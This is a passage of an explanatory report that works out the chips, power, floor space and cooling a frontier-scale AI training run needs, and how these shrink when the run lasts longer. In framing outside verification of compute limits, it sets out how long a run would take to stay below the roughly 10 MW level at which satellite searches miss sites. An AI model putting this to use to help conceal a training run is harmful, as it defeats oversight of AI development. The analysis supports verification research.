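# The minimum physical footprint of a frontier-scale AI training run

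## What a training run needs, and why its power draw can give it away

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. It requires chips, electricity, a building and cooling equipment. These make up the run's physical footprint, which for the largest models has reached the scale of heavy industry. A developer willing to train for longer, or with better chips, could use a smaller footprint. How much smaller matters in practice to anyone who hopes to detect a large run from outside.

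Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model guesses the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output) so that later guesses improve. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software makes behavior that scored well more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills taught this way. Both stages consist of arithmetic, and the amount of it is the usual measure of a run's size.

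### Counting a run in FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A run's compute budget is the total number of FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that researchers write them in powers of ten. For example, 5e26 is a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the pretraining total. Each fragment of text, or token, that passes through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Hence:

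compute budget ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the growth of AI computing, estimates that training it took 3.8e25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under the rule.

When a developer doesn't disclose such details, analysts can start from the hardware. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips with a combined peak speed of 7.5e18 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At that speed, GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP would take 32 days. No cluster sustains its peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, the same run would take 81 days.

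The compute budget does not fix the pace. Software divides each batch of text among the chips, which work on their portions at the same time and then pool the adjustments. A smaller number of chips can work through the same portions in turn and arrive at essentially the same model later. So, for a given budget, chips and time trade off against each other:

run length = compute budget ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

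The reference run here uses 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch estimates that the cluster had the computing speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 reaches about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would finish the reference run in about 145 days, and 10,000 would take about four years.

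Epoch's extreme example of using fewer chips for longer is a single 2024 iPad Pro, which performs about 38 trillion operations per second and would need some 400,000 years to finish the run. In practice the training could not start, because the model would not fit in the iPad's memory. Small clusters face the same limit. However long the developer is willing to wait, the chips must together hold the model and the working data of its training.

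Analysts use the H100-equivalent to add up different kinds of chips. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts Amazon's Trainium 2 chip at 1.3e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 2e15 for an H100, so three Trainium 2 chips make about two H100-equivalents. According to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The reference run's cluster would be less than one percent of that total.

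These figures can mislead because published totals often leave out the number format. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, because the numbers are shorter, but a FLOP in either format counts as one FLOP. A developer who can train in 8-bit without spoiling the model could in principle complete the same number of FLOPs in half the time.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a facility draws electricity, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for 100 days uses 240,000 megawatt-hours, the same as a site that draws 10 MW for 1,000 days. Their electricity bills may be similar, but the second site needs only a tenth of the electrical transformers and cooling, because engineers size that equipment for peak power, the highest draw the facility will reach. A longer run can therefore fit in a smaller building, even if it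 uses the same amount of energy.

Some of a facility's electricity doesn't reach its computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW, and most of the extra 20 MW goes to cooling and to losses in the electrical supply.

The largest data center that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, gives a rough idea of a whole facility's power use. It has about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and the computing speed of roughly 700,000 H100s, which is a little under 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At a round 1.5 kilowatts, the 145-day version of the reference run draws 150 MW. Energy efficiency, the useful training FLOP a facility gets from each joule it draws, is then 4e14 useful FLOP/s divided by 1,500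 watts, or about 2.7e11 FLOP per joule.

### Why outsiders look at the building

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so practically all the electricity it uses becomes heat. A facility that draws 150 MW therefore has to remove about 150 MW of heat throughout the run.

AI hardware makes this harder by concentrating the heat. Epoch describes an Nvidia rack of 72 chips that is a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Chillers then release it outdoors, either through towers that evaporate water or by blowing air across refrigerator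 coils.

The last step of cooling has to happen outdoors. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, satellite photographs show rows of cooling units around each building as it comes into service. To spot a data center, Epoch in effect advises looking for a building with many giant chillers beside it. Small facilities have less visible equipment, and published tests suggest that satellite searches find most sites only above roughly 10 MW.

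Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements care about that lower end because a state that had accepted a limit on training compute might try to exceed it in a building nobody had noticed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for safety duties, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), but inspectors cannot observe a FLOP total from outside a building. Power and time are easier to observe, and together they put an upper limit on how much computing a site can have done. Analysts of data-center growth also use the link between power and computing, but they start with known sites. Epoch tracks the power capacity of these sites through satellite images and permits, and has worked with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, to forecast how much more power AI training will require.

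Power draw exposes a facility far more readily than a particular training run, so the physical footprint is most informative about a site that is not supposed to exist. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complained that nobody outside the company could check whether it had. Metering the power at its sites would probably not have helped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the reference run would occupy some 8 percent of the fleet, and other work could fill the chips that a postponed run left idle. A run can also be spread across sites, and Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

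### The reference run and the moving frontier

In September 2026, Epoch AI's public summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after the model's release. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because most leading developers publish neither their hardware nor their data. For some closed models, Epoch has had to infer training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

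On 4 December 2026 Anthropic narrowed the uncertainty, in an unexpected direction, by stating that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The claim is Anthropic's own, has had no outside audit, and gives no total for any particular model.

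Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, pointed out that "most" is compatible with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models. He reasoned from a figure of 3e26 for Fable 5.0 and guessed about 1.5e27 for the model that Anthropic has postponed. The forum essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* had earlier put Mythos 5 at 1.3e27. These are informed guesses by outsiders, and Anthropic says that outsiders tend to guess too high. The reference run is therefore well above most of Anthropic's 2026 releases and possibly below the year's largest runs, so it is a reasonable middle case as well as the best documented one.

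For a fixed run length and chip type, the number of chips, the power and the heat all rise in proportion to the compute budget. The table shows other budgets under the same assumptions as above: 145 days, 40 percent utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Compute budget | What it corresponds to | H100-equivalents | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1e25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 4,200 | 6 MW |
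| 1e26 FLOP | Threshold in the California and New York laws | 20,000 | 30 MW |
| 5e26 FLOP | Reference run | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| 5e27 FLOP | Ten times the reference run | 1,000,000 | 1,500 MW |

The tenfold case would be too large for the New Carlisle site. A developer could still do it with the reference run's 150 MW by taking ten times as long, about four years.

Discussions of hidden training often blur the footprint of a fixed amount of compute, which shrinks as chips improve, with the footprint of a frontier run, which grows from year to year. The 2.1e25 FLOP in GPT-4's row was the frontier in 2023 and took 25,000 of the chips of the day. Now 4,200 H100s can perform the same amount of compute in five months, on the power of a modest data center.

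Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 percent a year, while the power draw of the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. If today's largest run draws 150 MW and both trends hold for two years, repeating that run will then take about 77 MW, and a new frontier run will take about 730 MW. Power grows more slowly than frontier compute, which Epoch estimates is growing roughly fivefold a year, because better chips and longer runs absorb part of the increase. Even so, Epoch expects the largest individual runs to draw between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. If these trends continue, power draw will become less useful for detecting a secret repeat of today's largest run, but a secret run that rivals those of the leading developers in 2030 would be harder to hide.

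That reassurance depends on frontier models continuing to need more compute, which has not always been the case. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier releases, but OpenAI broke the pattern. Kaplan argues, as reported by 机器之心, that better algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, so that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would now take 1e26 FLOP instead of 3e26. If he is right, the footprint needed for that level of capability fell by two thirds within a year, not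 counting any improvement in the chips.

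## The calculation: chips, power, floor space and heat against run length

However much compute a given level of capability needs, simple arithmetic is enough to work out the size of the building from the compute budget. The budget and the run length determine how fast the cluster must work, and therefore how many chips it needs. Power and floor space are proportional to the number of chips, and the heat output equals the power draw.

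### From a compute budget to a building

The relation between budget and time, rearranged to give the number of chips, is:

chips = compute budget ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × run length)

The run length is in seconds here, because chip speeds are per second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same division to estimate what two Chinese AI companies had spent on training. They divided each model's FLOP by peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rental price. For a physical footprint, watts and square metres take the place of the price:

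facility power = chips × facility watts per chip

floor area = chips × floor area per chip

heat = facility power

Facility watts per chip means the chip's share of everything the site draws, including the rest of its server, the network, the cooling and the losses in the electrical supply. Multiplying the power by the run length gives the energy, and the run length cancels out:

energy = compute budget × facility watts per chip ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation)

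With a fixed budget and a given type of chip, a training run uses a fixed amount of electricity, so a run that lasts twice as long draws half the power. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, uses the same relation to forecast the power demand of training, but warns that its terms may not be independent. A company that can train for longer may keep the same cluster and train a bigger model. That is a serious problem for a forecast, but it doesn't affect a calculation that holds the budget fixed.

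Two of the four inputs for the reference run on H100s are peak speed and utilisation. The peak speed is 1e15 FLOP/s, which rounds up Denain and Wu's figure of 9.89e14 by about 1 percent. Utilisation is 40 percent, the top of the 30 to 40 percent range that EPRI gives for most large runs.

The third input is the facility's power draw, 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to allow for other server and network equipment, and then by the site's PUE. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a PUE of 1.1, the average Google claims for its data centers, gives 1.4 kilowatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts a data center with 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. EPRI allows about 1.5 kilowatts per chip in large clusters, which is also roughly what New Carlisle's overall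 size implies.

Floor area is the roughest input. At 0.2 square metres per chip, a server with eight H100s is allotted 1.6 square metres for its share of the rack, the aisles and the supporting equipment.

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs 4e14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.46e19 per day, so a run of 5e26 FLOP takes 14.5 million chip-days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each chip-day uses 33.6 kilowatt-hours. The whole run therefore uses about 490 gigawatt-hours (GWh), whether it lasts three months or ten years.

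### The reference run on H100s

| Run length | H100 chips | Power drawn and heat released | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW | 29,000 m² |
| 145 days | 100,000 | 140 MW | 20,000 m² |
| 6 months | 79,000 | 111 MW | 16,000 m² |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 55 MW | 7,900 m² |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 28 MW | 4,000 m² |
| 3 years | 13,000 | 18 MW | 2,600 m² |
| 4 years | 9,900 | 14 MW | 2,000 m² |
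| 5.5 years | 7,200 | 10 MW | 1,400 m² |
| 10 years | 4,000 | 5.5 MW | 800 m² |

A 100-day run would take up about four football pitches, and a one-year run slightly more than one. Satellite searches begin to miss most sites below roughly 10 MW. At that power, the machines would fit on a fifth of a pitch but would need five and a half years to finish the run.

Water use gives some idea of the heat. To estimate Grok 4's water use, Epoch AI assumes that data centers consume an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 100-day run would use almost 9 million litres a day, about three and a half Olympic swimming pools, and the 10 MW run about 430,000 litres a day. Each run would use roughly 875 million litres in total. A site that cools its chips without evaporating water can avoid most of this water use, but it still has to release all of the heat.

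The reference run takes about 55 megawatt-years of energy, or 55 MW for one year, or 1 MW for 55 years. This figure scales in proportion to the compute budget. A run of 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, takes 11 megawatt-years and would stay under 10 MW if it lasted a little over 13 months. A run with ten times the compute of the reference run takes 555 megawatt-years, which is more than 50 years at 10 MW.

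Epoch AI's own estimate is that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 10.3 million chip-days, and 310 GWh to train. It based this on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. Both figures are well below the 14.5 million chip-days and 490 GWh derived above.

Most of the gap comes from the chip-hours. To perform Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, each H100 would have to sustain 5.6e14 useful FLOP per second, a utilisation of 56 percent. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a range of 17 to 55 percent for past training runs in its database, with GPT-4 at about 34, so Grok 4's utilisation would have been higher than any of theirs. Different assumptions about power explain only a small part of the gap. Epoch multiplies the H100's 700 watts by 2.03 for other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2, for a peak of 1.7 kilowatts,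 and assumes that the average draw during training is three quarters of that, or just under 1.3 kilowatts.

That is possible, particularly if xAI did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, but it seems at least as likely that one of the two estimates is off. Epoch warns that they rest largely on public statements from xAI, which are often vague. The effect on the footprint is modest either way. With Epoch's chip-hours and peak wattage, a one-year run needs 28,000 chips and 48 MW, compared with 40,000 chips and 55 MW in the table. Power falls by less than the chip count because Epoch's wattage per chip is higher.

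### What each further cut in power costs

Power multiplied by time is constant, so halving the power doubles the length of the run. Starting from the 100-day run, a developer can cut power from 200 MW to 100 MW by training for another 100 days. Cutting it to 50 MW adds 200 more days, the next halving adds 400, and the one after that adds 800 and still leaves the site drawing over 12 MW.

Each extra day also saves less power as the run gets longer. At 100 days, adding a day lowers the power needed by about 2 MW, and the run needs some 1,400 fewer chips. An extra day saves 150 kW at one year, 38 kW at two years, and only 5 kW at five and a half years, about the draw of four chips. Most of the possible power savings therefore come early. Stretching the run from 100 days to a year removes 73 percent of the original power. The second year removes another 14 percent of the original, and the third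 less than 5 percent.

Whether the later power savings are worthwhile depends on the developer's goal. For a developer fitting a run into an existing building with a 60 MW supply, a one-year run is enough. For one trying to stay below a detection threshold, reducing power doesn't help until it falls below that threshold. With H100s and a 10 MW threshold, the reference run would take longer than the period from the release of GPT-4 to late 2026.

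### When the chips do less useful work

Every formula divides by utilisation, so a run at 20 percent needs twice the chips, floor space and power of a run at 40 percent. The 40 percent used above is a good result, and developers don't always achieve it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady-state pretraining, 18 percent averaged over the run, including the slow periods after restarts, and a median of 13.7 percent for a later stage of training on longer texts.

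These percentages count only the arithmetic the model strictly requires. To save memory, a training program may discard intermediate results and recompute them later, and the Beam figures exclude that repeated work. A chip can therefore be busy and hot for much more of the time than its utilisation suggests.

Reinforcement learning typically achieves lower chip utilisation than pretraining. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning the model must generate its own attempts at each task one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token, so its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

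The attempts also differ in length. *RollPacker* (2025) reports measurements from 32 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, during training of a 14-billion-parameter model. The chips' processors were nearly 80 percent busy at the start of the writing phase, but once a chip had finished its short answers, it sat idle until the longest answer in the batch was done. In the training that *History Rhymes* (2025) examines, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76 percent of the phase.

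Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected measurements of the share of each training step spent generating answers. Earlier work had found roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, where answers were long, over 90 percent. In the paper's own test, the share was 49 percent with fairly short answers and 58 percent with longer reasoning.

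These shares give a rough utilisation for the whole step. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model writes and six for each token it then learns from, eight in all. If the learning phase runs at 40 percent utilisation, like pretraining, its six operations take as long as 15 would at peak speed. If writing fills 70 percent of the step, learning fills the other 30 percent, so the whole step takes as long as 50 operations would at peak speed. Only eight are performed, so utilisation is 16 percent. If writing fills 85 percent of the step, utilisation falls to 8 percent. Some methods also run a second, unchanged copy of the model over the text for comparison, which adds two operations but hardly changes the result.

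Denain and Wu made a similar assumption in their cost estimates, reasoning that text generation uses chips less fully than training. The body of their article gives 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent, a discrepancy that suggests how little anyone outside the companies knows. For pretraining they assumed 15 to 35 percent, because the companies were using H800s.

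How much this matters for the reference run depends on how xAI divided its compute between reinforcement learning and the rest of training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the company's statement that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but that ratio doesn't give reinforcement learning's share of either model's total. The table includes an even split as an illustration. All rows assume H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

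| Case | Utilisation | Chip-days | Power for a one-year run | Time needed at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best past runs | 55% | 10.5 million | 40 MW | 4.0 years |
| Nominal case | 40% | 14.5 million | 55 MW | 5.5 years |
| Low end of the usual range | 30% | 19 million | 74 MW | 7.4 years |
| Half the FLOP in pretraining at 40%, half in reinforcement learning at 16% | 23% | 25 million | 97 MW | 9.7 years |
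| All reinforcement learning, writing takes 70% of the time | 16% | 36 million | 139 MW | 14 years |
| All reinforcement learning, writing takes 85% of the time | 8% | 72 million | 277 MW | 28 years |

An even split therefore nearly doubles the footprint. It also makes Epoch's two estimates for Grok 4 harder to reconcile, because they imply a higher utilisation than the average pretraining run, and a run with so much reinforcement learning should have had a lower one. If the chip-hours are about right, xAI probably performed fewer than 5e26 FLOP, and a secret repeat of Grok 4 would need less power than in the nominal case.

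The reinforcement learning rows probably overstate what an efficiency-minded developer would need. The measurements come from synchronous training, in which learning starts only after all the writing is complete. Asynchronous systems let the two overlap, but the model then trains on text written by a slightly older version of itself. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for making the writing phase more efficient. Power may also rise less than the table implies. Waiting chips draw less electricity than working ones, so energy use grows more slowly than the number of chips, but the electrical supply still has to handle the moments when most chips are busy at once.

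A longer run on fewer chips may achieve better utilisation than a fast one. EPRI notes that larger clusters may suffer more from memory and communication delays. Restarts also waste more chip time in larger clusters. If chips fail at a steady rate, a run of 14.5 million chip-days will have about the same number of failures however it is arranged, but a failure that stops the whole cluster idles 145,000 chips in the 100-day version and 20,000 in the two-year version. If utilisation does improve with run length, the power required would fall slightly faster than in inverse proportion to run length.

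Even at 100 percent utilisation, which is unattainable, the reference run would take 2.2 years at 10 MW on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Moving to 8-bit could in theory halve that time, but EPRI doubts that developers would get the full benefit, partly because utilisation may fall.

### Whether a cluster can be too small

In the calculation so far, the cluster can be arbitrarily small if the run is allowed to take long enough. The best-known technical limits on cluster size are upper limits. Beyond a certain batch size, called the critical batch size, adding more text to the batch improves each parameter update very little, which limits how many chips can usefully work at once.

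Fewer chips can do the same work if the run lasts longer. Epoch AI sketches a 100-day run for a future model a hundred times the size of the reference run. The cluster makes about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. With roughly a seventh of the chips, it would make the same updates, one every 35 seconds, and finish in two years.

Memory does set a lower limit, as the iPad example showed. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory, gives the standard accounting for training in mixed precision, in which the computer does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keeps 32-bit copies of the important ones. Each parameter needs:

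- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which the latest batch would move it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the usual adjustment method, Adam, relies on

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, a figure *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details are known to Epoch AI, has 2 trillion parameters, which need 32 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so 400 chips would be enough if the software splits a single copy among them.

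A cluster of 400 H100s draws 0.56 MW and takes up 80 square metres. It would need 99 years to perform the reference run.

The true minimum is higher, because training also needs memory for intermediate results and temporary storage, and reinforcement learning needs another copy of the parameters to generate text. At 2 bytes per parameter, that copy adds only 50 chips. The intermediate results can take much more memory, depending on how the developer arranges the training. If all of this together took three times as much memory as the model, the minimum would be 1,600 chips and a little over 2 MW, and the run would still last 25 years.

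At 16 bytes per parameter, the 7,200 chips of the 10 MW cluster have enough memory for about 36 trillion parameters, eighteen times as many as Behemoth has. The two-year cluster could hold nearly 100 trillion.

Larger models need more chips to hold them, but developers also train them with more compute, so training on that minimum number of chips would still take many years. The future model in Epoch's example has 72 trillion parameters and a training budget of 5e28 FLOP. Holding it would take 14,400 H100s and 20 MW, and training it on those chips would take about 275 years. The time is shorter for Behemoth's own training. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, and only 288 billion of its parameters are active for any one token. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 5e25 FLOP, which would have taken ten years on 400 chips.

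The memory limit is not entirely firm either. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a way to move model states, such as the gradients and Adam's running averages, from the AI chip to its server's ordinary memory. This let a single chip train a model ten times larger than it otherwise could. If the method worked as well for Behemoth, 40 chips might hold it. They would draw 56 kilowatts and take just under a thousand years to finish the reference run.

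## Measurements of power, floor space and cooling in real clusters

For a run of any practical length, the size of the building depends on two round numbers from the calculation, 1.4 kilowatts and 0.2 square metres per H100. The power figure is based on manufacturers' ratings, and the floor-space figure is little more than a guess. Companies that train large models have become less willing to publish meter readings, but a national laboratory has metered one H100 server in detail, and Meta has described how it planned the power supply of a 150 MW site.

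### One server under load

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the electricity use of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The manufacturer rates the whole server, including its CPUs, memory and fans, at 10.2 kilowatts. The team ran three training jobs on it. Two trained the same image classifier, once with 512 images per batch and once with 4,096. The third adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about pictures. For an upper bound, they also ran a stress test in which the H100s multiplied matrices continuously while a second program kept the CPUs busy.

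The Llama job drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts and a peak of 8.42 kilowatts. The stress test peaked at 8.48 kilowatts, so training came within 1 percent of the most the team could make the server draw. Both peaks are about 17 percent below the server's rated power. The training peak works out to 1.05 kilowatts per H100, compared with 1.275 kilowatts at rated power.

The shortfall seems to come from the server's other parts rather than the H100s. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a mean peak of 696 watts for H100s under stress in a different machine, almost exactly their 700-watt rating. If the eight H100s in the Brookhaven server drew that much, they used 5.6 kilowatts in total, and the other parts used a little under 3 kilowatts, compared with the 4.6 kilowatts that the server's rating allows for them.

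A training run with low utilisation wastes energy as well as chips, even though its servers draw less power. In the two image jobs, the server drew a quarter less power with small batches (4.68 kilowatts against 6.26) but used four times the energy, because training took more than 26 hours instead of 5. The chips had too little to do and still drew a good deal of electricity. Even when idle, the server drew 1.86 kilowatts, almost a quarter of its draw during the Llama job.

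Measurements of a single server don't show how much power a cluster draws, because chips in a cluster also wait for data from other servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added power records that a cloud company had submitted with its results on a training benchmark, including some from jobs that ran on many servers. Even the heaviest workloads averaged no more than 76 percent of the server's rated power, or about 0.97 kilowatts per H100. Energy estimates that multiply rated power by training time were off by 27 to 37 percent, while a model based on the number of operations each server performed was off by 11 percent.

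### From the server to the site

The calculation's 1.4 kilowatts per chip came from Epoch AI's formula for peak power, which multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 and then by the PUE. The factor of 1.82 is the H100 server's 10.2-kilowatt rating divided by the combined rating of its eight chips, 5.6 kilowatts. It therefore includes a margin that the Brookhaven server never used, since that server's highest reading was only 1.5 times the chips' combined rating. But a cluster also needs network switches, storage and ordinary servers, which the AI server's rating doesn't include. The formula is about right only if the unused margin is large enough to cover the power this equipment draws.

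*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and calculates that the same 150 MW would support 108,000 H100s. Meta's planning figures allow 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of 16 H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per chip, which is close to the Brookhaven measurement. The network takes 6 percent, supporting servers add about 10 percent, and Meta sets aside another 10 MW for the site itself. The total is 1.39 kilowatts per chip, which is more than the 1.275 that Epoch's formula gives before PUE.

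Meta's 150 MW also appears to exclude most of the power for cooling. The site has five buildings with twelve main switchboards each, and Meta has traditionally assigned 2.5 MW of computing equipment to each switchboard, which gives exactly 150 MW. Each switchboard can deliver about 3 MW, and the plan reserves 2.7 MW for computing and 300 kW for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Cooling would then add about 11 percent to the computing load.

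A smaller cluster, the 24,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3, had 30 MW of capacity for computing equipment, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). The table scales all of these figures to 100,000 H100s.

| Source | Power for 100,000 H100s | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues, stress test | 106 MW | AI servers only, measured peak |
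| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Llama 3 cluster | 125 MW | Computing equipment |
| Epoch AI's formula without PUE | 127 MW | AI servers at their full rating |
| Ardestani and colleagues | 139 MW | Computing equipment, network, supporting servers, reserve |
| Epoch AI's formula, PUE 1.14 | 145 MW | Whole facility |
| EPRI, xAI's Colossus | 150 MW | Whole facility |
| Ardestani and colleagues, with cooling added | 154 MW | Whole facility |

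Published power figures for 100,000 H100s usually lie between 130 and 150 MW, mostly because they differ in what they include. Figures near 130 MW leave out cooling. The whole-facility figures agree to within 10 MW, which is closer than one would expect from such rough inputs.

PUE is the other source of disagreement. Epoch uses 1.14, the 2023 average for specialised AI data centers in a United States government report. The same report put the average for all American data centers at 1.43. EPRI cites an industry-wide fall from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022 and says large AI facilities typically stay under 1.3. These ratios of energy are usually averaged over a year, but a builder has to plan for the hottest afternoon. In the summer of 2025, cooling equipment on one of Meta's switchboards briefly drew more power than planned.

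Ratios based on capacity are therefore higher. Epoch AI's inventory of 96 large sites lists 15.1 GW for computing equipment and 19.6 GW in total, a ratio of 1.3. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that one of OpenAI's buildings in Texas has about 300 MW of computing equipment and 400 MW overall, a ratio of 1.33. So a PUE of 1.1 is reasonable for estimating a run's energy but optimistic for sizing its power supply.

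### Capacity, peak and average

A site's capacity is the most power its electrical equipment can deliver, and the actual load rarely gets that high. Operators have some choice in how much spare capacity to provide. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a cost model for powering American sites, sets capacity by adding up the maximum draw of every server. Meta provides less, allotting 49 kilowatts to a GB200 rack that would need 72 if every component drew its maximum at once.

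It can do this because a circuit breaker responds to both the size and the duration of an overload. One of Meta's main switchboards can carry 15 percent more than its rating for about a minute, and the smaller panels that feed the racks can carry 10 percent more than theirs for 17 minutes. Software lowers the chips' power limits when a switchboard gets within 3 percent of its rating. According to Meta, up to 10 percent of power capacity still goes unused because the racks don't divide evenly among the switchboards.

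Epoch AI reports that large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly finds that peak power is about 1.5 times average power, which puts the average at 67 percent of the peak. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) estimates the power draw of 155,410 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba from 185 days of job records, without meter readings. The average was 56 MW, or 82 percent of the maximum, a ratio lowered by the fleet's rapid growth. Within a single day the load varied by only about 6 percent.

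Only part of the gap between average power draw and capacity reduces the physical footprint of a training run. If a site is idle for a fifth of the year, the run takes longer, with no benefit to the developer. The useful part is the gap between servers' rated power and what they draw while working, which the Brookhaven measurements suggest is about a fifth of the rating.

Power also swings within fractions of a second during training, because thousands of chips finish a calculation together, wait while the network combines their results, and start again. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3, and its engineers added a command that makes the chips do pointless arithmetic during the pauses. On the newer site, a similar program can keep a GB200 drawing almost 800 watts and slows training by less than 3 percent. This smoothing protects the grid but raises average power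 closer to the peak, so the run uses more energy than its useful arithmetic requires.

The calculation also assumed that a slow run uses as much energy as a fast one. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) includes a small test of this. Training a weather-forecasting model took 32 hours and 145 kilowatt-hours on 16 H100s. On four H100s, with the same total batch size, it took 105 hours and 116 kilowatt-hours. The run took 3.3 times as long, but average power fell by a factor of 4.1. Each chip in the smaller cluster processed four times as much data at once, which probably explains most of the energy saving. A frontier run would give each chip enough data on a cluster of either size, so its saving is likely to be smaller.

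### Capping the power of each chip

An operator can also cap the power each chip draws. This reduces peak power without removing hardware, but it slows the chips down.

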